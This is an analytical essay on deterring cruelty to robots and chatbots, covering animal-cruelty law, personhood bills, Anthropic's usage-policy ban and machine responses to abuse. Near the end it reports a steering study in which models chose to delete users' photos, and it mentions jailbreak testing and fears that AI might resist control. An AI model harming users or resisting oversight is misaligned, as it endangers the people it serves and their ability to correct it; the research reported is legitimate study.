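The law once treated animals much as it now treats robots. In eighteenth-century England, a man could be sentenced to death for maliciously maiming someone else's cattle, but he could generally beat his own ox without being punished. Martin's Act of 1822 made it an offence to treat cattle, horses or sheep cruelly, whoever owned them.

Lawmakers often justified bans on animal cruelty as protecting public morals. In 1836 Massachusetts placed cruelty to animals among its offences against chastity, morality and decency, suggesting that the main concern was its effect on the community. Later courts put more weight on the animal. Mississippi's Supreme Court held in 1888 that the state's cruelty statute existed to benefit animals as creatures capable of feeling and suffering. England's Animal Welfare Act of 2006 also requires owners to meet an animal's needs,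 so an owner can break the law through neglect that nobody else sees.

Darling's law would stop at the stage of public morals unless there were evidence that robots feel. The history also weakens her second step, because attachment can't easily explain why the law protects a neglected dog that nobody loves. But attachment does seem to affect whose suffering counts. Many American cruelty laws exempt customary farming practices, though there is little reason to think that a pig feels less pain than a dog. Modern cruelty laws are probably based on suffering, while affection determines how seriously people take it. If people love a robot that can't suffer, the case for protecting it rests only on affection, which is the weaker basis.

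### Childlike sex dolls

Some countries already punish people for what they do with an object that can't be harmed. Australia made possession of a childlike sex doll a crime in 2019, with a maximum of 15 years in prison. Germany did the same in 2021, with a maximum of three years. British prosecutors have used the ban on importing obscene articles against people who import these dolls. Owning the doll is not a defence under any of these laws.

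In a 2014 article about robots made for acting out rape or child sexual abuse, the philosopher John Danaher argued that the criminal law may sometimes regulate conduct that is morally wrong even if it harms nobody else. In his view, acting out these crimes is wrong because the user either wants the real thing or is disturbingly insensitive to what the act means. He argued that this gives the state a reason to regulate it, though perhaps not a decisive one.

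Many people reject his first premise because they think the state should punish only harm or the risk of it. Legislators who favour the bans usually claim that the dolls endanger children, but the evidence for this is thin. By July 2017 British prosecutors had charged seven people with importing such dolls, and six of them also faced charges over child abuse images. These cases suggest that the dolls can help police find offenders, but they aren't evidence that owning one makes anyone offend. Seven people whom the authorities chose to charge are also a poor sample of owners. Others have suggested that child sex robots might keep some people from abusing children. Danaher later argued that researchers probably couldn't test this properly, and recommended great caution.

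The argument covers few cases of mistreating other machines. It might cover somebody who tortures a childlike robot while imagining a real child. But a man who swears at a chatbot over a recipe usually has no wish to abuse a real person, and his swearing has no settled meaning that he could be blamed for ignoring.

### Objections to a cruelty law for robots

A court would have to know which machines the law covers. *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013) describes a talk where the audience asked why people shouldn't worry equally about stuffed animals. Darling replied that children distinguish them from robots. But many toys now talk, and new products keep shifting the boundary. *The Almost People* (Ozturk, 2022) distinguishes social robots by their relative autonomy and their ability to interact socially with people. Both come in degrees, and a phone with a voice assistant has some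 of each.

Mistreatment is also hard to define. It is unclear, for example, whether a factory reset kills a robot that has learned its owner's habits. In animal law, courts can decide many hard cases by asking whether the animal felt pain, but a law for robots that feel nothing would have to judge an act by how it looks. It would need to exempt engineers who kick a robot to test its balance and psychologists who ask people to shake one until it cries.

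Freedom of expression is another obstacle to laws against robot abuse, especially in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that burning a flag in protest is protected expression, and an artist who smashes her own robot on stage to protest against automation could argue that this is protected too. In 2010 the Court struck down a federal law against selling depictions of animal cruelty because it covered too much lawful speech. Legislators could still ban the abuse of robots itself, as they do with animals. A ban on insulting chatbots would be much harder to defend, because insults consist entirely of words.

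Responding to Darling's talk, Tim Davies objected that her case was about character, whereas law generally deals with the consequences of what people do. The sex-doll laws are an exception, but they target conduct that almost everyone finds repugnant.

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued in 2020 that debates about robot rights distract from the people whom technology already harms. A law against cruelty to robots might likewise divert inspectors from cases of starving dogs, or suggest that cruelty is about how an act looks. Concern for one group can also help another. In 1874 Henry Bergh, the founder of New York's animal protection society, helped rescue a beaten girl named Mary Ellen, and her case led to the creation of a society for the protection of children. But animals can suffer, and Bergh's success in protecting them doesn't prove that protecting unfeeling machines would help anyone.

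### Bills that deny AI personhood

Legislators in several American states have moved to deny AI systems legal personhood, the status that lets a human or a corporation own property, sue and be sued.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars personhood for AI, animals, natural features and objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Excludes AI, animals and objects from the definition of a person | Law since 2023 |
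| Utah | Bars state bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI, animals and others | Law since 2024 |
| Ohio (House Bill 469) | Declares AI non-sentient and bars personhood | In committee in 2026, not passed |

The bill that goes furthest, Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and bar anyone from considering them conscious or self-aware. It would also stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and would make owners and users responsible for harm that AI causes. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the committee considering it and, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, wants to keep humans firmly in control of machines. Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) lists three hearings between 21 October and 13 November 2025, and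 the committee had added none by June 2026. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it by the end of the session on 31 December 2026. Missouri legislators introduced a similar non-sentience bill in 2025, but it did not become law that year.

None of these measures would prevent a law against cruelty to robots, because a state can limit what people may do to a being that isn't a legal person. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah deny personhood to animals as well as to AI, and all three punish cruelty to animals.

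Ohio's declaration would matter more, because under it a court could not convict somebody for making a robot suffer. It would not affect Darling's argument, which concerns the feelings of the people who watch. A later legislature could also repeal the declaration or make an exception to it. The greater worry is that if good evidence of sentience appeared, the law would still deny that AI is sentient until legislators changed it.

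### Certainty and severity

After a series of attacks on delivery robots in 2023, Interesting Engineering's *Food delivery robots are being robbed in the US* suggested heavy fines and perhaps jail for tampering with them. Research on crime suggests such penalties would have little effect. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people far better than the length of the sentence.

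In the model, doubling the chance of a penalty (p) deters as much as doubling its size (S). But being arrested is costly in itself, since it may mean a night in custody and an awkward talk with an employer. If A stands for these costs, the deterrent becomes

p(A + S)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of arrest (p) is 0.01, the harm to the offender from the arrest itself (A) is 80, and the harm from the sentence (S) is 20. The deterrent, p(A + S), is then 1. Doubling the sentence raises it only to 1.2, while doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 2. People also tend to care less about the last year of a long sentence than about the first night, because the last year is far off.

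Certain punishment doesn't always deter people. In Hawaii, a programme called HOPE gave people on probation a few days in jail promptly after each violation, and a 2009 evaluation found that they were 55 percent less likely to be arrested for a new crime. A later trial at four sites elsewhere in the United States found no such benefit.

The probability of being punished for damaging a delivery robot seems to be very low. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) reports that there are few arrests and few statistics. A spokesperson for the Philadelphia police said that they don't know about an attack unless somebody reports it. The head of Serve Robotics, which operates such robots, said it is "very rare" for his company to call the police, because it doesn't want to take up their time. A company that depends on a neighbourhood's goodwill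 may also prefer to accept some damage rather than have a teenager arrested.

In Lindsay Ouellette's survey of college students, one in five said they would consider aggression against a delivery robot for $100. If the only penalty were California's maximum fine of $1,000 for minor damage, the chance of paying it would have to exceed 10 percent for the expected fine to be more than $100. Doubling the fine would lower that threshold to 5 percent, which may still be well above the real chance. Jail would add to the expected penalty, but few first offenders can expect it for breaking a robot's flag or scratching its lid.

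Cameras should help deter people from abusing robots, but a recording raises the chance of being caught only if somebody recognises the face and follows it up. Starship Technologies says its robots carry 12 cameras and loud sirens. In Hollister, California, a robot surveying sidewalks recorded a man hitting another robot before he hit the one filming and poured what looked like beer on it. CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks* reports that police identified him and a second suspect only after arresting both men for unrelated reasons. In San Francisco, a burglar rode to and from his crime in a Waymo with 29 cameras, and police had arrested nobody when Hughes (2026) reported it in *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo*.

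The worst attacks on property can bring severe sentences. A man who burned a Tesla Cybertruck at an Arizona dealership received the federal minimum of five years (Fox News' *Tesla dealership arsonist learns prison sentence after pleading guilty in Cybertruck torching* (2026)). Such a sentence can do little to deter people who push over food delivery robots, because they can be confident that nobody will treat them as arsonists.

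Some attackers would be hard to deter however severe the penalty. The man at Changi Airport was ill, and others are drunk or in a rage. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement, so they were very likely not worried about the police. Their video, with a caption about protecting the world from AI, gained nearly 2.5 million views. Marvin told CNN that she would keep blocking robots after her citation, and a minor penalty may even bring a protester useful publicity.

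The most promising legal change would therefore be for companies to report every attack on a robot and bill the attacker for repairs whenever they can identify him. This wouldn't protect chatbots, because insulting one at home is not an offence, so the probability of punishment, p, is zero however severe the penalties for vandalism become.

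## Company rules against cruelty to AI models

A company can close a user's account for insulting its chatbot, even where the insults are legal. Anthropic seems to be the first major AI developer to explicitly forbid cruelty to its models. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, mentions abuse of its models alongside changes on elections, weapons and surveillance. The one-line rule in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which takes effect on 12 November, forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

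### What the rule forbids

Anthropic lists the ban last among nine kinds of cruel or psychologically harmful conduct. The other eight include bullying people, promoting self-harm and making sexual images of someone without consent. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* points out that only the new item protects the AI.

The policy's wording narrows the ban in three ways. A single outburst, however foul, isn't "sustained". But the policy gives no number of messages or hours, so it is unclear whether someone who types one insult a day for a year would break the rule. "Needless" implies that some abuse serves a purpose, as when a tester bullies a model to find out whether it will drop its safeguards. "Our models" limits the rule to Claude. Anyone who wants to abuse a chatbot can download another company's model and run it at home without an account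 that the company could close.

The phrase "abusive or cruel" is the hardest part of the rule to interpret. Cruelty usually means causing suffering on purpose or without caring, and Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude can suffer. The words make sense if they describe how the user behaves, whatever the model feels. *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that Anthropic did not immediately reply when CBS News asked what the words cover. Clarke's *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that a spokesperson did not comment on this either.

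Anthropic said the ban is only for extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. Presumably the company means no purpose other than the cruelty. If any purpose counted, the rule would forbid almost nothing, because even someone who torments a chatbot for fun has a purpose. English law has a similar difficulty with "unnecessary suffering" in animals, and courts deal with it partly by asking whether the conduct had a legitimate purpose. Anthropic hasn't explained which purposes count as legitimate. The exceptions also appear in its announcement rather than in the rule, so the company could narrow them without changing the policy's wording.

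The new rule therefore doesn't apply to the man who swears at Claude over a botched recipe, or to most of the people whose hostile messages Zeng and colleagues counted, since a flagged message or two is hardly sustained cruelty. Jailbreaks have an obvious purpose, but Anthropic forbids them in another part of the policy unless it has authorised them. Its ban on erotic chats covers much of the sexual harassment that researchers have recorded. The new rule mainly adds a ban on behaviour such as spending evening after evening telling Claude that it is worthless and about to be deleted.

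Even some extreme cases are hard to classify. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) discusses the ban alongside an online project called the "AI torture chamber". Researchers had reported a "pain axis" in AI models, and someone used the idea to torment chatbots until they produced desperate-sounding pleas. Anthropic did not mention the project. If someone did the same to Claude and called it an experiment, the company would have to decide whether publishing the pleas counts as research.

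### What happens to someone who breaks it

The Straits Times' *Anthropic bans ‘cruel’ behaviour against its Claude AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's ability to end conversations will remain the "primary enforcement mechanism". Anthropic's general policy also allows it to warn users, slow down or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts if it suspects they have violated any of its rules.

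In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) describes this as a last resort, for use when Claude has tried several times to redirect the user and there is no hope left of a productive conversation. Claude may also end a chat if the user explicitly asks it to. It may not do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, because that person may need the conversation.

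The user loses very little when Claude ends a conversation. They can't send another message in it, but their other conversations stay open and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the ended conversation and continue from there. Anthropic allowed this so that people would not lose a long and important exchange, but it also lets an abuser go back to the point just before Claude ended it and try something else.

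Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user gets 5 points of enjoyment from an evening of cruelty to Claude, and loses 0.1 points each time Claude ends a conversation and he has to open a new one. Even if he had to open ten, he would lose only 1 point. If losing his account would take away 100 points, however, a 5 percent chance of losing it would cancel the entire gain. Closing accounts could therefore deter people far better than ending conversations, but only if users believed their own accounts might be closed.

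Users have little reason so far to believe that Anthropic will enforce its rule against cruelty to AI models. TechRadar noted in October that nobody knew whether Anthropic would go on to ban users for cruelty. There seem to be no reports of a suspension for it, though the rule is too recent for that to mean much. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how often Claude ends conversations, saying only that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature. In 2025 a reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke Claude into leaving, but it kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). That was only one attempt, but the assistants that Guey and colleagues tested also seldom left.

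Some users may mistreat Claude in order to make it leave. Someone curious about what makes Claude end a conversation will count the ending as a success, and someone who wants to feel dominant may see it as a surrender. For these users, the feature would increase B, the gain from mistreatment, instead of the penalty for it.

Anthropic could make the penalty more serious by counting the conversations Claude ends with each user. A user might face no further penalty after the first, a warning after the third and a suspension after the fifth. Each ended conversation would then bring him closer to losing access, rather than only losing him a few seconds. The company hasn't said whether it keeps such a count. It would also have to make sure Claude rarely ended conversations by mistake, since a novelist writing a brutal scene might otherwise lose her account.

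Some accounts are worth much more to their users than others. Digital Trends' *You can argue with Claude, but don’t be a bully, says Anthropic* reports that Claude can now also end abusive chats in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A programmer who relies on it for work has far more to lose than someone with a free account and a spare email address. The policy forbids people to get around a ban with another account, but someone Anthropic has banned for cruelty may break that rule too.

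Businesses may end up enforcing the rule too. The policy also covers people who use Claude through another company's product, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a business may be exposed by what its users do and suggests that it check its terms of use. A shop that feared losing its chatbot would have a reason to cut off abusive customers. However, the firm expects the ban to have less impact than the headlines suggest, since Claude could already leave conversations.

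Ending abusive conversations may be worthwhile even if it deters nobody. If Claude can suffer, leaving would end that episode of suffering, although the user could start another straight away.

### What other companies forbid

The other large developers don't seem to have an equivalent rule. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban threats, intimidation and harassment, but under a heading about protecting people. Google's list of prohibited uses for generative AI forbids content that harasses or insults others, which in context means other people. Microsoft's code of conduct for consumer services forbids harming the service, but it gives examples such as transmitting viruses. xAI, the maker of Grok, asks users in its 2025 acceptable-use policy to be good humans and not to harm people. Repeatedly insulting one of these companies' chatbots would probably break none of these rules, unless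 the insults became sexual or served some other forbidden purpose.

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI also seem to focus on protecting real people. They have a commercial reason not to extend that protection to the AI. Customers pay for a companion that is always available, and one that ended the conversation after a quarrel would be a worse product for many of them.

A company can let its chatbot end conversations without believing that the chatbot has feelings. In February 2023, users provoked Microsoft's Bing chatbot into hostile replies and declarations of love. Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, saying that long sessions confused the model. The chatbot also began ending some conversations with a message that it preferred not to continue. The user then had to start a new conversation, much as users do when Claude ends one. Microsoft wanted to improve the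 answers and, no doubt, to avoid embarrassment.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, approved of Anthropic's ban. He had already written that "torturing AI is not OK" in 2025, when Anthropic introduced the ability for its models to end conversations. He doesn't seem to have added a similar ban for Grok.

### The case for protecting a model that may feel nothing

The Straits Times notes that the updated policy does not cite model welfare, which covers the interests an AI model might have and the measures a company takes in case it has any. Anthropic had cited model welfare as its reason for letting Claude end conversations. The company said that it remained highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status and wanted to find measures that require few resources and reduce the risk in case it does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The New York Times in February 2026 that nobody knows whether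 the models are conscious but that the company is open to the idea.

This is an argument about expected costs. If w is the probability that cruelty harms the model, H is how bad the harm would be, and C is what a precaution costs, then the precaution is worth taking when

wH > C

An abusive user loses only a few seconds when a model ends the conversation, so giving the model's welfare even a small moral weight could justify ending it. But this argument needs some evidence that the weight isn't negligible, because otherwise the same reasoning would also protect calculators.

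The evidence from Anthropic's tests is weak. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company examined the model's stated preferences and its behaviour. It found a strong preference against harmful tasks, a pattern of "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content, and a tendency to end such conversations in simulations when it could. These reactions arose mainly when users persisted after Claude had refused and tried to change the subject. But Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so we would expect similar reactions whether or not Claude felt anything. Its examples are also requests with a clear purpose, for sexual content involving minors and for help with terrorism. We can learn little from them about how Claude reacts to someone who torments it for no reason, which is the behaviour the new rule is aimed at.

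Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, rejects this approach. In a September 2026 essay quoted by CBS News and The Straits Times, he wrote that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". He accused Anthropic of effectively training Claude to think that it may be conscious and entitled to legal rights. He thinks something more capable than all of humanity will be hard to control, and may be impossible to control if it believes it has rights. If he is right, C includes a greater chance of losing control of AI, and a small w is no longer enough to decide the question.

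Anthropic's defenders can reply that the rule gives Claude no rights against its maker. Anthropic can still retrain Claude, switch it off or withdraw the rule. The rule also exempts the hostile testing that researchers need in order to learn how models behave under pressure. A ban on cruelty doesn't require legal personhood for AI any more than it does for animals. Suleyman's certainty is also hard to justify, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. He wants companies to avoid building AI that seems conscious at all, but a model trained to deny having feelings would deny them even if it had some.

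Suleyman can answer that the danger is what small concessions lead to. Claude can already withdraw from certain users, and it can now stop a working session in Claude Code. Future models will probably also learn from text about the ban and the argument over it. None of this shows that a model will come to resist its developers. But anyone who says the rule has little downside is assuming that it won't contribute to such resistance, and neither side has evidence about whether it will.

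There is better evidence that people may find it harder to control machines they feel sorry for, since some of those who heard the Nao robot beg left it switched on. Anil Seth thinks a ban could be good for users' characters, but he worries that treating AI as if it were conscious could weaken human oversight. A company could try to get the benefit without the risk by saying plainly that the rule is there for users' sake, though the phrase "toward our models" suggests that the models are the victims.

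Others have defended or explained the rule without appealing to AI consciousness. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at the AI services firm Sparq, told AFP that AI systems reflect at scale what people put into them, and that this is reason enough for the change. Some Reddit users suspect that Anthropic simply wants politer training data, though TechRadar found no hard evidence for this. Safety may be another reason. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that letting models end conversations had some relevance to alignment and safeguards, without going into detail. When a writer for Marks & Clerk asked Claude why the ban might be necessary, Claude said in part that sustained hostility might make a model perform worse, citing Anthropic's research that concepts related to emotion can affect a model's output. Claude's answer is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives, but the claim about performance can be tested.

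Engadget quotes the journalist Kat Tenbarge as saying that big technology companies will moderate violence against AI "before they ever moderate violence against women and minorities". This is unfair as a description of Anthropic's written rules, because the list that bans cruelty to its model already banned bullying people and making sexual images without consent. But writing a rule takes almost no effort, and she would have a strong case if a company enforced the ban on cruelty to its model more diligently than its rules protecting people.

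### Whether a rule strengthens or weakens conscience

A penalty can make people behave worse if it replaces a moral reason with a price. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of recording late pickups, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for being more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, while the other four saw no such change. Apparently the parents had felt bad about making a teacher wait, and now felt that they were paying for her time.

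Psychologists and economists call this crowding out. In the model, the fine raised the external sanction S but lowered the moral cost M by more. Suppose that a rule changes M by an amount D, which may be positive or negative. The rule then reduces mistreatment only if

pS + D > 0

With the invented numbers above, the expected sanction from an ended conversation (pS) is 0.05. If the rule lowers users' moral cost by more than that (D below −0.05), it backfires. If it raises their moral cost by 1 point, that increase deters twenty times as much as the sanction does. Because the sanction is so small, whether the rule helps depends almost entirely on whether D is positive or negative.

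Unlike the fine, Anthropic's rule prohibits cruelty instead of charging for it. A user can't carry on once his account is closed, but an ended conversation is more like a fine, because it only delays him by a few seconds. Knowing that Claude can leave might also ease his conscience in a way that a fine wouldn't. He may conclude that Claude doesn't mind as long as it stays, and let it decide whether he should stop, when he should have decided that himself.

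The exceptions could have a similar effect on ordinary rudeness. Digital Trends correctly reassured readers that they were not in trouble for having typed something rude to a chatbot. But someone who used to feel a little ashamed of swearing at Claude may now conclude that only extreme cruelty is wrong.

However, a rule can only crowd out a moral motive that people already have. The Haifa parents knew the teacher and could see that she wanted to go home. Many chatbot users feel no guilt at all, as we saw with people who took money from machines, so a rule can't reduce their guilt. It might instead lead them to think that decent people aren't cruel to chatbots.

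Even a token penalty can support a norm in this way. Some Swiss cantons used to impose a trivial fine on people who didn't vote. In 2007 the economist Patricia Funk found that turnout dropped after cantons abolished compulsory voting. This suggests that the law had mattered as a statement of civic duty, though most of those voters already believed in that duty.

It may also matter who makes the rule. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld had people contribute money to a common pool. A mild penalty for contributing too little hardly helped when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose when the participants had voted for it. This is partly because a vote shows people that others intend to cooperate. Claude's users didn't vote on Anthropic's rule, and those who think it absurd may enjoy breaking it.

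Most users will never read the policy, so any effect it has on their consciences will probably come through the news. According to Clarke's headline, Anthropic had banned users from "bullying" Claude, which sounds much broader than the actual rule. If the headline makes people politer, they will be responding to a stricter ban than the one Anthropic adopted.

Anthropic could measure the effect by showing the rule to half of its new users when they sign up and comparing how often the two groups abuse Claude. It should track insults as well as extreme cruelty, in case the rule discourages one but makes the other seem acceptable. After a few months it could remove the notice and keep counting, because the effect may outlast the rule. When the day-care centres in Haifa dropped their fine after twelve weeks, parents kept arriving late as often as they had while it was in force.

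## Machines that protest, withdraw or hit back

Everyone who insults a chatbot sees its reply, while most users never read the company's policy. The machine's response can change almost any term in the model. A robot that drives away removes the benefit of abusing it (B), while one that whimpers may raise either the moral cost (M) or the benefit, depending on the attacker. Designers choose these responses, so they partly determine how strongly people are deterred from abuse.

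### Moving out of reach

Children in a Japanese shopping mall abused a robot, and its polite requests to let it pass did little to protect it. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) therefore presents a program that makes the robot leave before the abuse begins.

The robot estimated the risk of abuse from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the area was and how tall the people nearby were. It treated anyone shorter than 1.4 metres as a child. The risk was high when an encounter was long and involved several short people with nobody tall nearby. The engineers combined this estimate with a simulation of pedestrian movement so that the robot could choose an escape route toward adults. In a trial in the mall, children abused the robot less often when it used this method.

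Adults help because a parent may scold the child, which raises p, and a stranger may frown, which raises q. This can work even if the child doesn't feel guilty or think that the robot has a mind. But a delivery robot following the same rule would approach three drunk men at midnight, since they are all taller than 1.4 metres. It also can't turn back whenever it meets a school group, and avoiding children means that those who only wanted to say hello lose their chance.

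A robot can also withdraw without moving away. When a child hits Shelly, a robot tortoise built by engineers in South Korea, it pulls its head and limbs into its shell and stops playing for a while. This reduced the abuse and kept the children interested, provided that the pause was the right length. If the pause is too short, children hit the robot just to make it hide, and if it is too long, they will presumably lose interest. The pause also interrupts the other children's play, so they have a reason to restrain the child who hit Shelly. Claude can similarly withdraw by ending a conversation, but this doesn't interrupt other users, so they have no such reason to step in.

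### Robots that sound hurt

The sirens on Starship's delivery robots draw attention to an attacker without suggesting that the robot is in pain. A crying robot appeals to the attacker's pity, and this worked on most people in Marieke Wieringa's boring-task test. Either sound can backfire with children who attack a robot to see how it reacts.

Wieringa also warns that companies could make money from displays of pain. Her example, reported by Radboud University, is a new Tamagotchi (the virtual pet that children had to keep alive) that owners would have to pay to feed. She wants governments to regulate when robots and chatbots may express emotions, but opposes a complete ban because such displays could be useful, for instance in therapy.

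Companion apps already do something similar. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and his colleagues reported that popular apps often answered a user's goodbye with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, even though the user had done nothing cruel. These tactics kept people chatting for longer.

Yet most of Wieringa's participants agreed that robots should respond realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence is not acceptable. Her warning may still hold, since someone who approves of a robot that cries when kicked could later be manipulated by one that cries when she cancels her subscription. A regulator could treat the two robots differently based on whether the crying stops when the kicking stops or when the owner pays. The company earns nothing from the crying in the first case, but in the second it charges the owner for relief from guilt that it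 caused.

The participants' reason also doesn't require a display of pain. A robot could signal that violence is unacceptable by saying "stop" or shutting down, without implying that it suffers. It is hard to say whether this would deter people as well as crying does, because Wieringa's test compared a crying robot only with a silent one. If plain words worked nearly as well, designers would have little justification for making robots cry.

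### Answering an insult

Until 2019, Apple's Siri answered some sexual insults with "I'd blush if I could", which sounds more like flirting than protesting. Researchers have since compared several other replies.

In 2020 Hyojin Chin and her colleagues had 98 people insult, threaten or swear at three voice assistants. One avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one hit back. People felt guiltier and less angry after talking to the empathetic assistant than after talking to either of the others. But they were abusive because the experiment required it, and someone who is really furious with Alexa may find an empathetic answer patronising.

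A 2021 study of real users supports this. Haojun Li, Dilara Soylu and Christopher Manning tested replies to people who had been offensive to a conversational program on Amazon's Alexa, and counted how many offended again. Empathetic replies worked better than avoidance or counterattack, and suggesting a new topic and using the person's name, if they had given it, also helped. With a standard evasive reply, 92 percent offended again, compared with 43 percent for the best combination.

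This is some of the strongest evidence that a machine's words can reduce abuse, since nobody had asked these people to be rude. But it doesn't show that they felt guilty, because someone who is asked about films may just start talking about films. In the model, changing the subject lowers B by offering something more interesting to do, which would work even on a person with no conscience. The program used prepared replies, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a current language model.

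Rebukes can work too, at least when the machine withholds something. In a 2018 experiment with 20 adults, Michael Bonfert and his colleagues tested a voice assistant called Eliza that refused impolite requests. People began saying "please" significantly more often. Afterwards, many of them denied that Eliza was entitled to politeness or criticised its attitude. They had probably learned what the assistant required without changing their views on how to treat it, so the refusal acted as an external sanction and left M largely unchanged.

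There is less evidence about humour. Steve Worswick had the impression that stoicism encouraged people to bully Mitsuku, which suggests that a sharp joke might work better. But people who laughed at the Nao robot's warnings about stolen cookies kept touching it. A joke could easily increase the abuse by giving a bored user another reason to stay. Complete silence is the least entertaining response, but a user may mistake it for a fault and repeat the insult.

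The reply that people like best is not necessarily the one that stops abuse. In 2019, Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser asked people to rate how appropriate various replies to abuse were, and polite refusals consistently scored well. But the raters were onlookers, and an abuser may find a polite refusal easy to ignore.

Assistants can also reward politeness. In 2018 Amazon introduced a feature that had Alexa thank children for asking nicely when they said "please", and Google added something similar to its assistant. Rewards can crowd out a good motive, just as fines can. In a 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper and his colleagues, nursery-school children who had been promised a certificate for drawing later spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had been promised nothing. Alexa's thanks are probably safer, because praise seems to do less damage than prizes. A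 more likely problem is that children say "please" by rote, in the tone they would use for an order.

### Hitting back

A machine that retaliates makes abuse riskier but gets little sympathy. Bartneck and Keijsers found that viewers judged a robot more harshly than a man for hitting back at its abusers. A company that built such a robot could expect lawsuits and bad publicity, so retaliation by commercial machines will probably remain verbal. Even verbal retaliation can make matters worse by angering users, which gives them more reason to continue the abuse. Chin's counterattacking assistant left people angrier than the empathetic one did.

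Some people are polite to AI because they fear revenge. Future, the company that publishes TechRadar, surveyed users in late 2024. Among the Americans, 67 percent said they were polite to AI. That included 55 percent who thought it was the right thing to do and 12 percent who wanted to be safe in case of an AI uprising. Fewer than one in five of the polite users therefore gave fear as their reason, and some of those were surely joking.

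Fear of a future AI is a weak deterrent even for someone who takes it seriously. The AI would have to gain power, know who had insulted its predecessors, and care about it. Even then, it would have no obvious reason to punish them, because punishment can't prevent an insult that has already happened. Nautilus reports a gentler version of the argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks people should build trusting relationships with AI systems because these will one day be more powerful than humans. That gives people a reason to be trustworthy as well as polite, even if no AI ever holds a grudge.

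Even a tiny chance of punishment could make politeness worthwhile, since saying "please" takes only a few keystrokes. The same chance is less likely to deter cruelty, because the people who most need deterring enjoy it and would have to give up that enjoyment.

### An experiment on simulated pain

Abuse might also be dangerous if it disturbed a model's judgement. Nautilus reported in October 2026 that researchers had driven a chatbot to escape simulated pain by harming users, for instance by deleting their photos. The study's results don't support the idea that the model was trying to escape. Valen Tagliabue led the research, although the magazine calls Cameron Berg the lead author.

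Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, examined 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They recorded the activity inside each model as it read sentences about pain, then did the same for control sentences about fear, other bad events, harmless bodily sensations and so on. The difference gave them a pattern that they call the pain direction:

pain direction = average activity for pain sentences − average activity for control sentences

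They also removed patterns that were already prominent in the control sentences. In all 25 models, the resulting pattern was stronger when a user insulted the model or dismissed its work than when the user described their own suffering. Threats to shut the model down produced more of the fear pattern than of the pain pattern.

Researchers can add such a pattern to a model's activity while it runs, which is called steering. Tagliabue and his co-authors did this with three Qwen 2.5 models that they had first trained to stop denying that they had feelings. Each model had to choose between two buttons with different descriptions. No photos or files were really at stake. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

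| Choice | No steering | Random pattern | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos rather than do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos rather than turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos rather than their spam | 0% | 19% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights rather than turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

None of these buttons was described as relieving pain. When a button was described that way and harmed nobody, the steered model pressed it less often than the unsteered model (56 versus 86 percent). The steered model tended to press a relief button again if the first press had left the steering on, but this tendency was almost as strong when the researchers steered it with a random pattern.

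Steering also seems to have confused the model. When the researchers asked which button was better and then which was worse, it picked the harmful one both times on 52 percent of prompts. It was also as likely to delete itself as to hurt the user. Both results make its choices look more like impaired judgement than revenge.

The result without steering is the most relevant to someone who insults chatbots. The researchers took 140 conversations in which a user gaslit, insulted or dismissed the model, then offered it the button that only caused harm. The model never chose that button in 560 attempts. Deleting family photos is an extreme option, so hostility might still lead to milder harm. The steering also worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and all the models in the button experiment came from one model family.

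*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) also found these harmful choices. When steered toward pain, the same Qwen model deleted the photos rather than turn on a lamp in 80 to 83 percent of trials, with or without the extra training about feelings. When steered toward sadness, it did so in only 16 to 29 percent.

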